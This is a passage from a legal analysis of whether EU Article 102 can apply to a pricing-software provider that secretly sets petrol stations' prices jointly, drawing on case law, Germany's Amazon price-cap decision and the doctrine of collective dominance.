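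The excessive-pricing test is difficult to apply to the provider because the provider does not sell petrol. Courts have applied the test to what a dominant firm charges for its own product or service, such as bananas, vehicle certificates or the right to play music. None of the excessive-pricing cases that Monti and de Streel discuss concerns a price that one independent firm set and another charged.

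Article 102(a) prohibits a dominant firm from "directly or indirectly" imposing unfair selling prices, and it does not say that those prices have to be the firm's own. It could therefore cover a provider whose price goes straight to the pump, because that provider decides what drivers pay. This reading is reasonable, but no court has tested it on facts like these. The argument is much weaker if the software only recommends prices, because a manager then chooses to accept the recommended price, and it is difficult to say that the provider imposed anything.

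An authority could instead challenge the provider's fee, which is undoubtedly the provider's own price. Joint pricing lets the provider charge each station up to 225 more per period, and the authority could argue that this extra amount pays for nothing of legitimate value. But this would address only part of the harm, because the two stations together can pay at most 450 extra, while drivers overpay by 1,350. A station that pays the full 225 is no worse off than it was under competition, so it has little reason to complain.

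### Why the usual reasons for caution are weaker here

Authorities have reasons to avoid cases about high prices. Monti and de Streel point out that high prices attract new competitors, that the prospect of high profits encourages firms to invest, and that an authority that orders a price cut has to keep checking the price, as a regulator would. They recommend a higher standard for intervening against exploitation than against most kinds of exclusion. They identify five Commission decisions that found excessive prices, all of which also involved another concern, such as barriers to trade between Member States.

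Most of these objections are weaker against joint pricing. The extra 15 on the pump price does not reward a station for better petrol or the provider for a better forecast, since the provider could supply the same forecasts while pricing each station separately. An authority could order the provider to stop counting one station's profit when it sets another's price, and inspect the program to check that it had, without deciding what petrol should cost. High prices might attract a new station, but that station might well buy the same software.

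So joint pricing would be a better exploitation case than most, if the law lets an authority bring it against the provider.

### Harm on a market where the provider does not compete

Harm in the petrol market does not rule out an abuse by a provider that is dominant in software. In *Aéroports de Paris*, the operator of the Paris airports had charged airline caterers discriminatory fees. It was dominant in running the airports and did not compete in catering, but the Commission treated the distortion of competition between the caterers as an abuse, and the Court of Justice upheld the Commission's decision in 2002.

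The Court had been stricter in *Tetra Pak* (1996), holding that Article 102 requires a link between the dominant position and the abuse. That link is normally missing when a firm dominates one market and its abusive conduct takes place on another. But the provider's case is closer to the airport operator's, because it calculates the joint price while supplying its software, on the market it dominates, and only the effects fall elsewhere.

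In a more recent judgment, *MEO* (2018), the Court considered the motive of a dominant collecting society that had charged a broadcaster more than its competitor for performance rights. As Monti and de Streel explain, the Court observed that the society was not active on the broadcasters' market, so it was not clear why it would want to harm one of its own clients. If the client went out of business, the society might lose revenue. Joint pricing, by contrast, makes a pricing provider's typical customer more profitable and lets the provider charge a higher fee, so the Court's reasoning about motive makes the allegation against the provider more believable.

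These cases do not fully cover drivers, because the caterers and the broadcaster were the dominant firm's own customers, whereas a driver has no dealings with the provider. In its 2001 *Deutsche Post* decision, about mail that German businesses had posted from the United Kingdom, the Commission treated the senders as Deutsche Post's trading partners even though their relationship with it was only indirect. Drivers are one step further removed, because Deutsche Post delivered the senders' letters, while the provider supplies nothing to drivers and only raises the prices they pay.

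### Hidden joint pricing as an unfair trading condition

The stations are the provider's customers, so a claim about its terms for them avoids that difficulty. The leading judgment is *BRT v SABAM* (1974), about a Belgian collecting society that made authors assign it all their present and future rights. The society could keep exercising those rights for five years after an author left. The Court held that a dominant society could abuse its position by imposing obligations "not absolutely necessary for the attainment of its object" that unfairly restricted its members' freedom. A national court had to consider each clause's effect and their combined effect.

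Compulsory data sharing would be hard to condemn under this test. A provider can argue that its forecasts need data from many stations, just as the society needed rights from many authors, and the Court gave the society considerable latitude. A clause that lets the provider use one station's confidential sales figures to set a rival's price goes further than forecasting requires, but the two uses may be hard to separate within a single program.

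Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, has used abuse proceedings against similar terms. According to its *Proceedings against Amazon*, Amazon agreed in 2019 to narrow its exclusions of liability and the rights that marketplace sellers had to give it over their product materials. The case ended with those changes, so it produced no ruling on when such terms are abusive.

Joint pricing fails the *SABAM* test more clearly, because the software works well without it. The provider might object that joint pricing is not a "condition", since it appears nowhere in the contract and the customer never accepted it. Accepting that objection would reward concealment, because a provider could then lawfully do in secret what it could not lawfully write into its terms.

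The bigger problem is that the customers may be better off. Monti and de Streel read the case law as requiring the dominant firm to gain an anticompetitive advantage "at the expense of the counter-party". In the two-seller example, each station loses its freedom to price independently, which the Court protected in *SABAM*, but its profit rises from 1,800 to 2,025 before any increase in the fee.

That result depends on the two sellers being identical. Suppose the second seller has a unit cost of 40 instead of 10, with demand unchanged. The provider maximizes their combined profit, which it can do partly by moving sales to the lower-cost seller.

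| | Sellers compete | Provider prices jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost seller's price | 44 | 55 |
| Low-cost seller's units sold | 68 | 60 |
| Low-cost seller's profit | 2,312 | 2,700 |
| High-cost seller's price | 56 | 70 |
| High-cost seller's units sold | 32 | 15 |
| High-cost seller's profit | 512 | 450 |

Combined profit rises from 2,824 to 3,150, but the high-cost seller loses 62 per period. It is paying for software designed to send the seller's customers to a rival. In a conventional cartel it would have asked for compensation or refused to join, but here it does not know that the software is coordinating prices.

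This seller has a convincing claim under *SABAM*. It could also argue that the provider discriminated against it, contrary to Article 102(c), by putting it at a competitive disadvantage. Drivers lose far more than this high-cost seller does, so the claim covers only a small part of the harm. But an order to stop pricing the sellers jointly would also help drivers, even if the authority relied only on the harm to the seller. An authority using this theory would do best to look for customers whose sales fell after they installed the software.

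### Limiting production to the prejudice of consumers

Article 102(b) gives "limiting production, markets or technical development to the prejudice of consumers" as an example of abuse. At the joint price, the two identical sellers together sell 90 units instead of 120, so output falls by a quarter and consumers are worse off. Unlike the rule on unfair prices, this provision does not depend on who charged what to whom.

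Monti and de Streel find that the Commission has used Article 102(b) against several kinds of harm, including a monopolist cutting output to raise prices. In *Suiker Unie* (1975), a dominant suger producer had prohibited its distributors from selling in certain areas, which shows that the limitation can fall on the customers' sales as well as on the dominant firm's own. In 1982 the Commission condemned British Telecommunications for restricting a telex-forwarding business, even though British Telecommunications gained nothing directly from the restriction.

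The case law also suggests limits. In *Höfner and Elser* (1991), Germany's Federal Office for Employment had the exclusive right to match employers with job seekers, but it could not meet the demand for executive recruitment. The Court considered that an abuse could arise where a monopoly was "manifestly not in a position to satisfy the demand". Monti and de Streel conclude that the conduct has to be egregious, and that high entry barriers or state regulation usually protect the dominant position. A court might not find it egregious that two stations still sell three quarters of what they would sell under competition.

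A more basic objection is that almost any price increase reduces sales, so if a price increase were enough, an authority could always use Article 102(b) to avoid the demanding *United Brands* test. A court would want to prevent that, and could do so by confining the provision to cases where a dominant firm restricts sales that *other* firms would have made in competition with each other. That would cover the sugar producer and the provider, but not a monopolist that charges a high price for its own bananas.

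With that limit, Article 102(b) fits joint pricing better than any other example of abuse in the Treaty. The argument is weak, however, in that it would extend *Suiker Unie*, where sugar distributors faced an explicit ban on sales, to a price that prevents sales. A station that charges 55 remains free to sell to anyone who will pay it.

### Whether joint pricing excludes anyone

Exclusion has been the European Commission's main concern for decades, so an authority would be making a more familiar case if it could show that joint pricing keeps competitors out. Under the Commission's test, the conduct must both depart from competition on the merits and be capable of having exclusionary effects.

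The first part should be easy to satisfy. Competition on the merits means, in principle, that consumers benefit from lower prices, better quality and wider choice, and joint pricing gives them none of these. The Commission regards misleading information as a strong indication that a firm has departed from competition on the merits, particularly when the firm misleads a public authority. A provider misleads its customers if it sells its software as a way to find the best price for each station when the program maximizes the stations' combined profit. The Commission also gives weight to a firm's use of resources that come with its dominant position, which could include data from most of the stations in a region.

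The second part is harder because the many exclusionary effects the Commission lists, from driving competitors out to making it harder for them to grow, are mainly effects on the dominant firm's own competitors. The two petrol stations are its customers, and neither leaves the market or has trouble entering it. An authority need not prove direct harm to consumers in an exclusion case, but such harm, including higher prices, cannot take the place of exclusion.

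A bold advocate could rely on the European Commission's general definition of exclusionary abuse, which covers a dominant firm's use of abnormal methods to hinder the remaining competition in a market or stop it from growing. The argument would be that petrol stations compete in a market and joint pricing ends that competition. But the Commission then explains what it means by exclusionary effects, and the courts would be unlikely to accept a claim of exclusionary abuse if no firm had been excluded.

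#### Rival software companies

The provider's competitors are other software companies, and joint pricing could put them at a disadvantage. Suppose a rival's program is just as good but prices each station separately. A station using it in a competitive market earns 1,800, compared with 2,025 under joint pricing, so the rival would have to charge 225 less per period to win that station's business. The station, which does not know about the joint pricing, would conclude that the dominant provider's software was better.

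But joint pricing can also help a rival provider. If the other station stays at 55, a station that leaves the scheme can undercut it and earn more than it did in the scheme, which makes the honest rival's product very attractive. Exclusion is therefore plausible only if one departure is enough to bring the joint price down, as may happen with just two or three sellers. In a market with hundreds of stations, the high prices are more likely to attract rival providers than to keep them out.

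Brunton instead argues, following the US complaint, that RealPage's data exclude competitors. More landlords bring more confidential data, which improves the algorithm and attracts more landlords. An executive said that the company had no "true competitors", mainly because of its data. Brunton compares this with the "positive feedback loop" in the EU's 2007 *Microsoft* judgment, where a software platform's popularity encouraged others to develop products for it, which made it more popular still. He thinks Article 102 would probably cover conduct like RealPage's.

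He accepts that a feedback loop is not an abuse in itself, because it can be a feature of the market. He argues that the abuse is in the link between the data and the loss of competition among landlords, which means a newcomer can compete only by doing something similar. RealPage has denied all the allegations.

Brunton's theory could be a good case against a provider that obtained its data unlawfully, but it isn't really a case against joint pricing. A provider that pooled its customers' data and then priced each of them separately would have the same advantage over its rivals, while one that coordinated prices using only public data might not exclude anyone. The theory would cover many providers that coordinate prices, but the abuse would be how they collect data rather than what drivers pay.

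#### Conduct that is harmful by its very nature

The European Commission offers a possible shortcut for conduct that is "by its very nature harmful to competition", for instance because the dominant firm has no economic interest in it except to restrict competition. Once an authority establishes that conduct is of this kind, it does not have to analyse the two parts of the test separately. The Commission thinks that a firm could only very exceptionally avoid a finding of abuse by showing that no exclusion was possible, although the EU courts have not decided whether a firm may make that argument.

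There is a good case that joint pricing belongs there. If the same stations had agreed to charge 55, they would have committed the most obvious infringement of Article 101, and no one would have asked about the actual effects. The Court of Justice has held that Articles 101 and 102 must be interpreted consistently. It would be strange to treat a dominant firm that fixed competitors' prices on its own more leniently than competitors that agreed to fix them.

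However, all of the Commission's examples involve harm to a competitor: payments to customers for not selling a rival's product, a deal with distributors to replace a rival's product, the dismantling of infrastructure that a rival needed, and arbitrary rules that let a dominant firm refuse rivals access. Consistency between Articles 101 and 102 also has limits, because the Court allows for each article's specific characteristics, and Article 101 expressly covers price fixing. The provider can add that it has an ordinary economic interest in joint pricing, namely higher fees. That is a poor defence, since the extra fees exist only because competition has disappeared, but a court might accept that this interest takes the conduct outside the Commission's main example.

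### An abuse that is not on the Treaty's list

If none of these categories fits, an authority can argue for a new one. The Court of Justice held in *Continental Can* (1973) that the Treaty's examples of abuse are not exhaustive. The Court has since accepted abuses that the Treaty does not mention, such as a margin squeeze, in which a dominant supplier leaves rivals too little room between its wholesale and retail prices.

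The facts of *Continental Can* make it a better precedent than its usual place in footnotes suggests. The Commission had objected to a dominant packaging company's takeover of a competitor when the EU had no merger regulation. The company argued that a takeover was not an abuse. The Court replied that Articles 101 and 102 serve the same aim, so it would make no sense to prohibit firms from restricting competition by agreement while allowing a dominant firm to eliminate it by merger. The Court thus read Article 102 broadly to close a gap left by Article 101.

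Unilateral coordination leaves a similar gap. Joint pricing has the same effect on the two stations' prices as a merger between them. If a dominant firm is not allowed to eliminate competition by buying a competitor, it is arguably also not allowed to eliminate competition between its customers by taking over their pricing.

*Continental Can* differs from the provider's case because the packaging company was strengthening its position on a market where it already competed, whereas the provider has no position in petrol to strengthen. Also, although the Court accepted the principle, it annulled the Commission's decision because the Commission had not defined the relevant market properly.

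The open list removes one objection but does not supply a test. The European Commission writes that Article 102 applies to all practices by dominant firms that "may directly or indirectly harm the welfare of intermediate and final consumers". Taken literally, that would cover every high price a dominant firm charges, which cannot be right after *United Brands*. Monti and de Streel complain that the Court has been more willing to extend Article 102 than to explain its limits.

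A workable rule would have to be narrower. Under it, a dominant supplier might commit an abuse if it uses its service to set competing customers' prices for their combined profit, when the service does not require this. The rule would not cover a provider that merely pools data, or one whose popular software happens to produce similar prices. Nor would an authority have to calculate a fair price for petrol. The policy case for such a rule is strong and precedent offers respectable support, but no court has yet adopted one.

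### Germany's decision on Amazon's price caps

The Bundeskartellamt's decision of 5 February 2026 came closer than any of these older cases to treating control over other firms' prices as an abuse. It prohibited Amazon from using its existing price controls on independent sellers on amazon.de, which accounts for about 60% of online retail sales in Germany. The platform has more than 200,000 independent sellers, according to PPC Land's *Germany bans Amazon from controlling third party seller prices on marketplace* (2026). They make about 60% of its sales, and Amazon's own retail business makes the rest.

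#### How the caps worked

Linklaters' *Amazon's price control scheme prohibited*, a law firm's account of the decision, reports that Amazon used algorithms, statistical models and machine learning to monitor sellers' prices. It calculated a changing price cap for each product from current and past offers on its own platform and from prices elsewhere. Sellers remained formally free to charge what they liked, but an offer that was too expensive could disappear from the site or lose its place in the "Featured Offer", the prominent box through which most marketplace sales are made.

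| Amazon's classification | When it applied | What happened to the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing error | The price was far above Amazon's cap | Amazon removed it from the marketplace |
| Price too high | The price was above Amazon's cap | Amazon excluded it from the Featured Offer |
| Uncompetitive price | The price with shipping was above the lowest price at an outside competitor | Amazon excluded it from the Featured Offer and showed the seller a competitive price |

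Amazon warned sellers in its terms that they could lose visibility, but did not explain there how it set the caps. When a seller's price triggered the mechanism, Amazon notified the seller and asked them to change it. In a preliminary assessment, the Bundeskartellamt (2025) said that Amazon could also rank such offers lower in its search results and exclude them from advertising. If no seller met the cap for a product, the Featured Offer could disappear.

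#### Why the authority objected

Linklaters reports that the authority's first concern was that the caps interfered with sellers' freedom to set prices and could drive out small and medium-sized sellers that could no longer cover their costs. The second was the effect on the rest of online retail. If Amazon immediately matches another shop's price cut, that shop gains few customers from it and may decide not to cut its price. The authority also criticized the lack of transparency. It did not object to low prices as such, and pointed out that Amazon could have encouraged them less harmfully by reducing its own fees.

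Amazon's position as a competitor mattered throughout the case. SpaceDaily quotes the authority's president, Andreas Mundt, as saying that because Amazon competes directly with the sellers, influencing their prices "is only permissible in the most exceptional cases".

Amazon may now use price controls only in exceptional cases such as price gouging. Even then, it must consider factors besides price, such as delivery speed, explain how the mechanism works, and tell each affected seller which price and threshold triggered the control. It may not remove the Featured Offer just because every price is higher than it would like.

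The authority also ordered Amazon to give up about €59 million. This is disgorgement of the economic benefit from the infringement, not a fine, although some reports called it one. The authority was using this power, which Germany reformed in 2023, for the first time. The law now presumes that an infringement benefited the company, and that the benefit was at least 1% of its relevant turnover in Germany.

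The case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which has scheduled a hearing for 26 January 2027 (Schebitz 2026, *BGH verhandelt über Preiskontrollen bei Amazon*).

#### How much of it applies to a pricing provider

The decision helps the case against a provider in one important respect, because the authority did not need to find an agreement between Amazon and its sellers, or among the sellers. It treated one firm's influence over the prices of many independent firms as that firm's own abuse, and it treated the sellers' freedom to set their prices as worth protecting in itself. It had warned in its preliminary assessment that the mechanism "could serve to coordinate Marketplace prices" according to Amazon's own ideas. A provider that secretly replaces a station's own best price with a joint one interferes with the same freedom, and does so even less openly.

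The comparison is weak in one respect, however, because Amazon penalized sellers for choosing their own prices, whereas the stations bought software to set prices for them. The provider can therefore say that they gave up this freedom voluntarily. But they gave it up for their own profit, and the provider used its control over their prices for another purpose.

The provider's conduct is also easier to condemn than Amazon's because it pushes prices up, whereas Amazon kept them down. *A Bee in the Bundeskartellamt's Bonnet*, a Wolters Kluwer post, criticises the Amazon decision because shoppers may now see more expensive offers in the Featured Offer. That objection would not apply to an order that lowered the price of petrol from 55 to 40.

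But whether prices are pushed up or down also matters to the legal theory. Low price caps can squeeze out sellers that compete with Amazon, and automatic price matching can discourage rival online shops. Both forms of exclusion benefit Amazon as a retailer, and much of the authority's reasoning depends on that retail business. The provider has no petrol stations of its own, and the high prices it coordinates make it easier for an independent station to survive.

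The legal basis of the Amazon decision is a further difficulty. The Bundeskartellamt relied on Section 19a of the German Competition Act as well as on Article 102 and Germany's ordinary abuse rules. Section 19a applies only to companies that the authority has found to be of paramount significance for competition across markets, as it found Amazon to be in 2022. According to the Wolters Kluwer post, Section 19a requires much less economic proof. A specialist in petrol pricing would be very unlikely to qualify, so an authority would have to prove the abuse under Article 102 alone. If the Federal Court of Justice upholds the Amazon decision on Section 19a alone, the ruling will leave largely open whether Article 102 would have been enough.

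## The case for treating the firms involved as collectively dominant

A provider that sells only software has no position of its own on the petrol market, and each petrol station may be too small to be dominant. Article 102 allows the stations to be considered together, because it prohibits abuse by "one or more undertakings". The EU courts have read those words to mean that independent firms can jointly hold a dominant position, which lawyers call collective dominance. CeCo's *Collective Dominance*, a glossary entry from a Chilean competition-law centre, notes that US law does not expressly recognize the concept.

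An authority could argue either that the stations are collectively dominant on the petrol market, with the provider as an outsider that helps them, or that the provider and the stations form one dominant group. In the two-seller example, the stations make every sale, so they are obviously dominant if they count as one entity. It is harder to show that they act together when neither knows that anyone is coordinating them.

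### How the courts came to count several firms as one

The Court of Justice explained collective dominance most fully in a case about Cewal, a liner conference whose routes linked North Sea ports with Zaire and Angola. A liner conference is a group of shipping companies that run regular services at common rates. To remove their main independent competitor, Cewal's members matched or undercut its rates on ships sailing at about the same time as its own, a practice known as "fighting ships". The Commission found that the members had abused a joint dominant position.

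Under the Court of Justice's judgment in *Compagnie Maritime Belge Transports v Commission* (2000), a court must first ask whether the firms form a collective entity in relation to their competitors, trading partners and consumers. If they do, it then asks whether that entity is dominant and whether it has committed an abuse. An agreement between the firms does not by itself make them a collective entity, but carrying it out may link their conduct so closely that they act as one on the market. A court may also find a collective entity without an agreement, based on other connections between the firms, including the structure of the market.

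In *Gencor* (1999), a merger case, the EU's lower court, then called the Court of First Instance, had already held that market structure alone can link the members of a tight oligopoly, a market with very few sellers, because each can anticipate how the others will react. In *Airtours* (2002), the same court annulled the Commission's ban on a merger between two British tour operators because the evidence of future coordination was too weak, and it listed what the Commission should have proved. Marinova (2025), in *Collective Dominance Under Scrutiny*, traces how the *Airtours* test then spread from mergers to abuse cases.

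### Four conditions for tacit coordination

The European Commission now uses four conditions, taken largely from *Airtours*. The firms must be able to reach common terms, monitor each other and deter departures from those terms, and outsiders must not be able to undermine the coordination. The Commission warns against applying the conditions mechanically, because they are meant to show whether the coordination works as a whole.

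#### Common terms

Competitors need a shared idea of how to coordinate. They reach one more easily if they are few and similar and the market is stable. The two identical sellers might reach 55 without help if one raised its price and waited for the other to follow.

Sellers with different costs would find this much harder. If one seller's unit cost is 10 and the other's is 40, the prices that maximize their combined profit are 55 and 70, and neither seller could easily guess them. A provider with both sellers' data can calculate them. The Commission writes more generally that algorithms from platforms or third parties "may facilitate tacit coordination even in markets characterised by asymmetries".

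But a provider can find the right prices without the sellers having any shared idea of what those prices are. Each seller receives only a price for its own product.

#### Monitoring

Each firm must be able to tell whether the others are keeping to the same strategy. A petrol station owner can read a rival's price from across the road. Landlords and hotels may find this harder, especially if rivals give private discounts, but the Commission considers that artificial intelligence and algorithms can make such markets easier to observe. Lovdahl Gormsen's *Collective dominance* cites *Brannigan*, a UK case about local newspapers in which the tribunal doubted that prices must be transparent in every case.

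The provider can see all its customers' prices, but the condition concerns what the sellers themselves can know. An authority could reply that a seller whose software tracks its rival's prices has the means to know them, even if no manager ever looks. This reply is fair if the seller could get the prices from the software, but weak if the provider keeps them secret.

#### Deterrence

Each firm must have a reason not to undercut the others. The Commission accepts that the prospect of a return to normal competition may be enough, and an authority does not have to show that any firm has retaliated.

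In the two-seller example, undercutting gains a seller about 253 once, then costs it 225 per period if both prices fall back to 40. Suppose the seller values each period's profit at a fraction d of the previous period's. Undercutting does not pay if 225d/(1 − d) is at least 253, so d must be at least 0.53. If prices take four periods to fall back, d must be at least 0.85. Stations that change their prices several times a day would easily meet both thresholds.

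Whether prices fall back to 40 depends on what the software does when one customer overrides it. The table shows three possibilities after both prices have had time to settle.

| What the software does for the remaining customer | Overriding seller's price | Remaining customer's price | Overriding seller's profit | Remaining customer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its price at 55 | 43.75 | 55 | about 2,278 | about 1,519 |
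| Maximizes both sellers' combined profit | 42.14 | 48.57 | about 2,066 | about 1,736 |
| Maximizes the remaining customer's profit alone | 40 | 40 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

A program that keeps maximizing combined profit after a seller overrides its price does not deter undercutting, because that seller ends up with 2,066 per period, more than the 2,025 it earned at the joint price. Undercutting leaves the seller worse off only if the program stops including that seller's profit in the total it maximizes. An authority would therefore have to find out how the program reacts to a price cut, as well as how it sets prices when everyone complies.

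Deterrence fails completely for the high-cost seller in the example with unequal costs. That seller earns less under joint pricing than under competition, so it would gain from a return to competition. It stays in the scheme only because it does not understand how the scheme works. A provider could instead choose prices that leave both sellers better off than under competition, though their combined profit would be lower than in the example. Coordination between unequal sellers would then be sustainable in the way the Commission describes.

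#### Pressure from outside

Competitors and buyers must not be able to defeat the coordination. Drivers buy small amounts and have no bargaining power, so the main threat is another station that doesn't use the software and charges less than 55. The Commission treats a combined market share above 50% as an indication of dominance unless there is evidence to the contrary. The only two stations in a small town would easily pass that mark, but a provider's customers across a whole country might not.

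### What the Commission changed after its 2024 draft

The European Commission's 2024 consultation draft of its *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* used much the same four conditions, but its section on collective dominance did not mention algorithms. Most of the later changes make the theory easier to use against firms that share software.

| Point | 2024 draft | 2026 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
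| Third-party algorithms | Not mentioned | May help even dissimilar firms to coordinate |
| Observing rivals | Requires "sufficient market transparency" | Requires a sufficient degree of observability, which algorithms may improve |
| Consequences of undercutting | Must be severe and timely | Must be credible and timely |
| Return to normal competition | Not mentioned as a deterrent | May be a sufficient deterrent |
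| Links between levels of the supply chain | Not mentioned | Can support collective dominance |
| Combined share above 50% | A strong indication of dominance | An indication of dominance |

The change in deterrence matters for the two sellers because a return to 40 would cost each of them 225 per period, or about 11% of its profit. Lawyers could dispute whether that loss is severe, but the threat is credible because it only requires each seller's software to price for that seller alone.

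The Commission also suggests, in a footnote, that as algorithms spread, authorities may more often find tacitly coordinating firms to be collectively dominant. It admits that it has rarely enforced Article 102 against such firms. Both the footnote and the passage on third-party algorithms describe software that helps sellers coordinate with each other. Neither covers the case where the provider does all the coordinating and the sellers know nothing about it.

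### Sellers who do not know they are coordinating

The case law on tacit coordination assumes that firms understand their situation. In *Gencor*, each trader "is aware" that if it cut its prices, its rivals would do the same. In *Airtours*, each member of the oligopoly comes to prefer a common policy "as it becomes aware of common interests". Under the legal theorist Oliver Black's definition, which CeCo sets out, each firm must rely on the other's conduct and know that they share an aim, but they need not communicate.

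Two stations unaware that the software coordinates their prices do not meet this description. Each charges 55 because it wrongly believes that the software has found the best price for its own business, not because it is counting on its rival to stay at 55.

An authority could answer that the Court of Justice asks whether firms act together "from an economic point of view". When one program sets both prices to maximize combined profit, the stations behave as a single owner would, whatever their managers believe. This reading is reasonable, but it would extend the law a long way, because a firm that understands nothing about the coordination has not adopted a common policy.

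The theory works better for sellers who understand part of what is happening. Suppose both stations notice that price cuts in the town stopped soon after they installed the software. Each sees the other at 55 and leaves its own price alone, because a cut would start a price war. The provider has not told either station how it calculates prices. Article 101 allows firms to observe and adapt to their rivals, so an authority might struggle to prove a concerted practice. The stations would still have a good chance of meeting all four conditions for collective dominance.

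This situation could easily develop out of unilateral coordination, as customers begin to rely on high prices they did not arrange. Collective dominance would cover the customers from that point on, but not while they suspected nothing.

### The provider and its customers as one group

An authority does not have to prove the four conditions if the firms are linked by more than a shared market. The European Commission lists cooperation agreements, cross-shareholdings, joint ventures and shared directors, as long as these lead the firms to act as a collective entity. The links may also be between firms at different levels of the supply chain, such as a software provider and a petrol station. The Commission cites only two precedents for such links, the *Irish Sugar* judgment of 1999 and its own 2005 decision on Coca-Cola.

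Marinova considers the emphasis on such links outdated, because firms can coordinate without them. But relying on them would help a case against a pricing provider. In *Irish Sugar*, the lower court held that firms in a joint dominant position can commit an abuse together or individually. The provider could therefore be the only firm that commits the abuse, while the stations contribute most of the market power. Nor would the provider need a position of its own in the market where drivers buy petrol.

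#### How close the links must be

The group consisted of Irish Sugar, a sugar producer, and its distributor. The court rejected the argument that the distributor's economic independence ruled out collective dominance. It upheld most of the Commission's decision and reduced the fine to about €7.9 million, according to CMS's *CFI upholds decision against Irish Sugar, but reduces fine slightly*.

A software licence is a much weaker link than the one between the producer and distributor. Lovdahl Gormsen describes those two firms as so close that they nearly counted as a single economic unit, and as plainly acting to maintain their joint position. A pricing-algorithm provider may have hundreds of customers who can each cancel their licence and don't know of any joint position to maintain.

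The competition scholar Renato Nazzini proposes a test that would suit the provider's case better. As CeCo summarizes it, firms at different levels can be collectively dominant if their links give them the ability and the incentive to act as one. Automatic pricing gives the provider and the stations the ability, and they also have the incentive if they share the gains from joint pricing. The high-cost station loses money, so it would have to be left out of the group even though the provider sets its price in the same way. The test is therefore a poor fit for customers who never chose to take part.

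*Compagnie Maritime Belge* helps an authority somewhat, because it accepts that firms can become a collective entity by implementing an agreement. The provider's licences are agreements, and running the software implements them. But Cewal's members had all joined the same conference, whereas each station has contracted only with the provider. If a station thought it was buying a pricing service just for its own use, it is difficult to see how its licence makes it part of a group.

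#### Dominance on a market where the provider does not trade

*Piau* suggests that an organization can be dominant on a market without buying or selling there. Laurent Piau challenged the rules by which FIFA, football's world governing body, licensed players' agents. The clubs, not FIFA, bought the agents' services. KSB, a Czech law firm, reports that the Court of First Instance nonetheless disagreed with the Commission and saw FIFA as representing the clubs on that market.

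The Court of First Instance's *Piau* (2005) still rejected the complaint, so the judgment is an example of dominance without abuse. But the finding of dominance has lasted. In July 2026 the Court of Justice described FIFA as dominant on the market for agents' services in international transfers, according to MLex's *National courts must assess FIFA agent rules' compliance with EU law* (2026).

A provider whose prices go straight to the pump takes part in the petrol market more directly than FIFA took part in hiring agents, because it decides what drivers pay. But FIFA could speak for the clubs because they belonged to it through their national associations and played under its published rules. The stations have not asked the provider to represent them as a group. *Piau* therefore helps an authority answer the objection that the provider sells no petrol, but not the objection that it and the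 stations have no common policy.

### Whether high parallel prices are an abuse

To establish an infringement, an authority that proves collective dominance must also prove an abuse under the tests for exploitation or exclusion. The Court of Justice held in *Compagnie Maritime Belge* that a finding of dominance "is not in itself a ground of criticism", and that this applies equally to firms that are dominant together.

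Those tests were developed mainly for single firms and fit tacit coordination poorly. Marinova argues that firms that coordinate tacitly have little reason to exclude anyone, because attacking a rival could upset the understanding that keeps prices high. On this view, the high prices are the only plausible abuse. The 2026 guidelines cover only exclusionary conduct, so they explain in detail when such firms are dominant but not when their prices are abusive.

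Marinova goes too far in treating exclusion as implausible. Lovdahl Gormsen gives the example of a firm targeting a newcomer to protect a collectively dominant position. Pricing software could do this automatically. If an independent station opened in the town, the software could cut the price at the nearest customer's station and hold 55 everywhere else, much as Cewal used its fighting ships. A case against this targeted price cut would be far more familiar to an authority than a case against the price of 55.

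Scholars have disagreed for decades about whether the high prices are enough. Marinova lists Giorgio Monti, Albertina Albors-Llorens and Nicolas Petit among those who think collective dominance is useful because it can catch harmful conduct that Article 101 misses. Richard Whish, Brenda Sufrin, Barry Hawk and Massimo Motta are among those who consider Article 102 the wrong tool. Lovdahl Gormsen accepts that a case about excessive prices is possible in theory but thinks the Commission is unlikely to bring one.

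Marinova would make such cases easier by using the prices to help prove dominance as well. If independent firms behave in a way that would make sense only if they held market power together, their behaviour is evidence that they do. She relies on *Irish Sugar*, where the court said an abuse must be identifiable as "one of the manifestations" of a joint dominant position.

That passage supports less than this. The court was explaining that not every member of the group has to take part in the abuse, and it said in the same paragraph that joint dominance may be deduced from the firms' market position. *Compagnie Maritime Belge* also requires an economic assessment of that position before any examination of abuse. Parallel prices can be part of the assessment, but an authority that relied on little else would be using the same fact to prove both dominance and its abuse.

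Marinova's inference is even weaker when the sellers do not know that their prices are coordinated. A station then charges 55, when it could earn more at 43.75, because it trusts its software. That is odd behaviour for a competitor, and so the kind of evidence Marinova has in mind, but it shows that the provider is using the two stations' combined market power.

### Punishing sellers for rational behaviour

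Critics object most strongly that a seller in an oligopoly cannot help noticing its rivals. A station that expects its rival to match any price cut acts sensibly by keeping its price at 55. To comply with a ban, it would have to ignore what it knows or charge whatever price the authority considered fair. Lovdahl Gormsen warns that the Commission might be condemning a situation that is "natural" in such a market. Article 101 also deliberately leaves firms free to adapt to their rivals, and it would be strange if Article 102 took that freedom away.

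Supporters reply, correctly, that consumers lose just as much as they would from a cartel, but this does not show what the station should have done differently.

There is a better reply when the stations share software, because a station can avoid using a program that takes its rival's profit into account, even though it can't avoid knowing its rival's price. An authority could order the stations to use only software that prices each of them separately. Each could still watch the other and respond in its own interest, so the order would not require anyone to behave irrationally.

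Marinova cites Edward Green, Robert Marshall and Leslie Marx, who argue that competitors seldom coordinate without communicating, except in very simple and transparent markets. If they are right, market structure alone does not explain why prices in a complicated market rise soon after competitors adopt the same software.

These replies justify action against sellers who know, or at least suspect, what the software does, but they do not justify punishing a station that neither knows nor suspects. A dominant firm has a special responsibility not to distort competition, whatever the reasons for its dominance, and an authority can prove abuse without proving intent. A small station could therefore infringe Article 102 by leaving its software switched on, without knowing that it was dominant or that anyone had coordinated its prices. Under *Eturas*, a court cannot presume knowledge from the sending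 of a message alone, so a rule that made stations liable with no message at all would be hard to defend.

A court could avoid that result by treating sellers as acting together only if they knew of the coordination, but the theory would then no longer cover purely unilateral coordination. It could also follow *Irish Sugar* and hold that only the provider committed the abuse, but it would first have to accept that the provider and its unsuspecting customers formed a single group.

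## The case that Article 102 does not fit and new rules are needed

Every way of applying Article 102 to a provider's joint pricing would require a court to go further than it has before. A legislature could instead regulate the conduct itself. The rule would cover providers of any size, and they would know in advance what their software may not do. Dorner favoured this approach, and two American states have since passed laws on shared pricing software.

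### What a wider Article 102 would still miss

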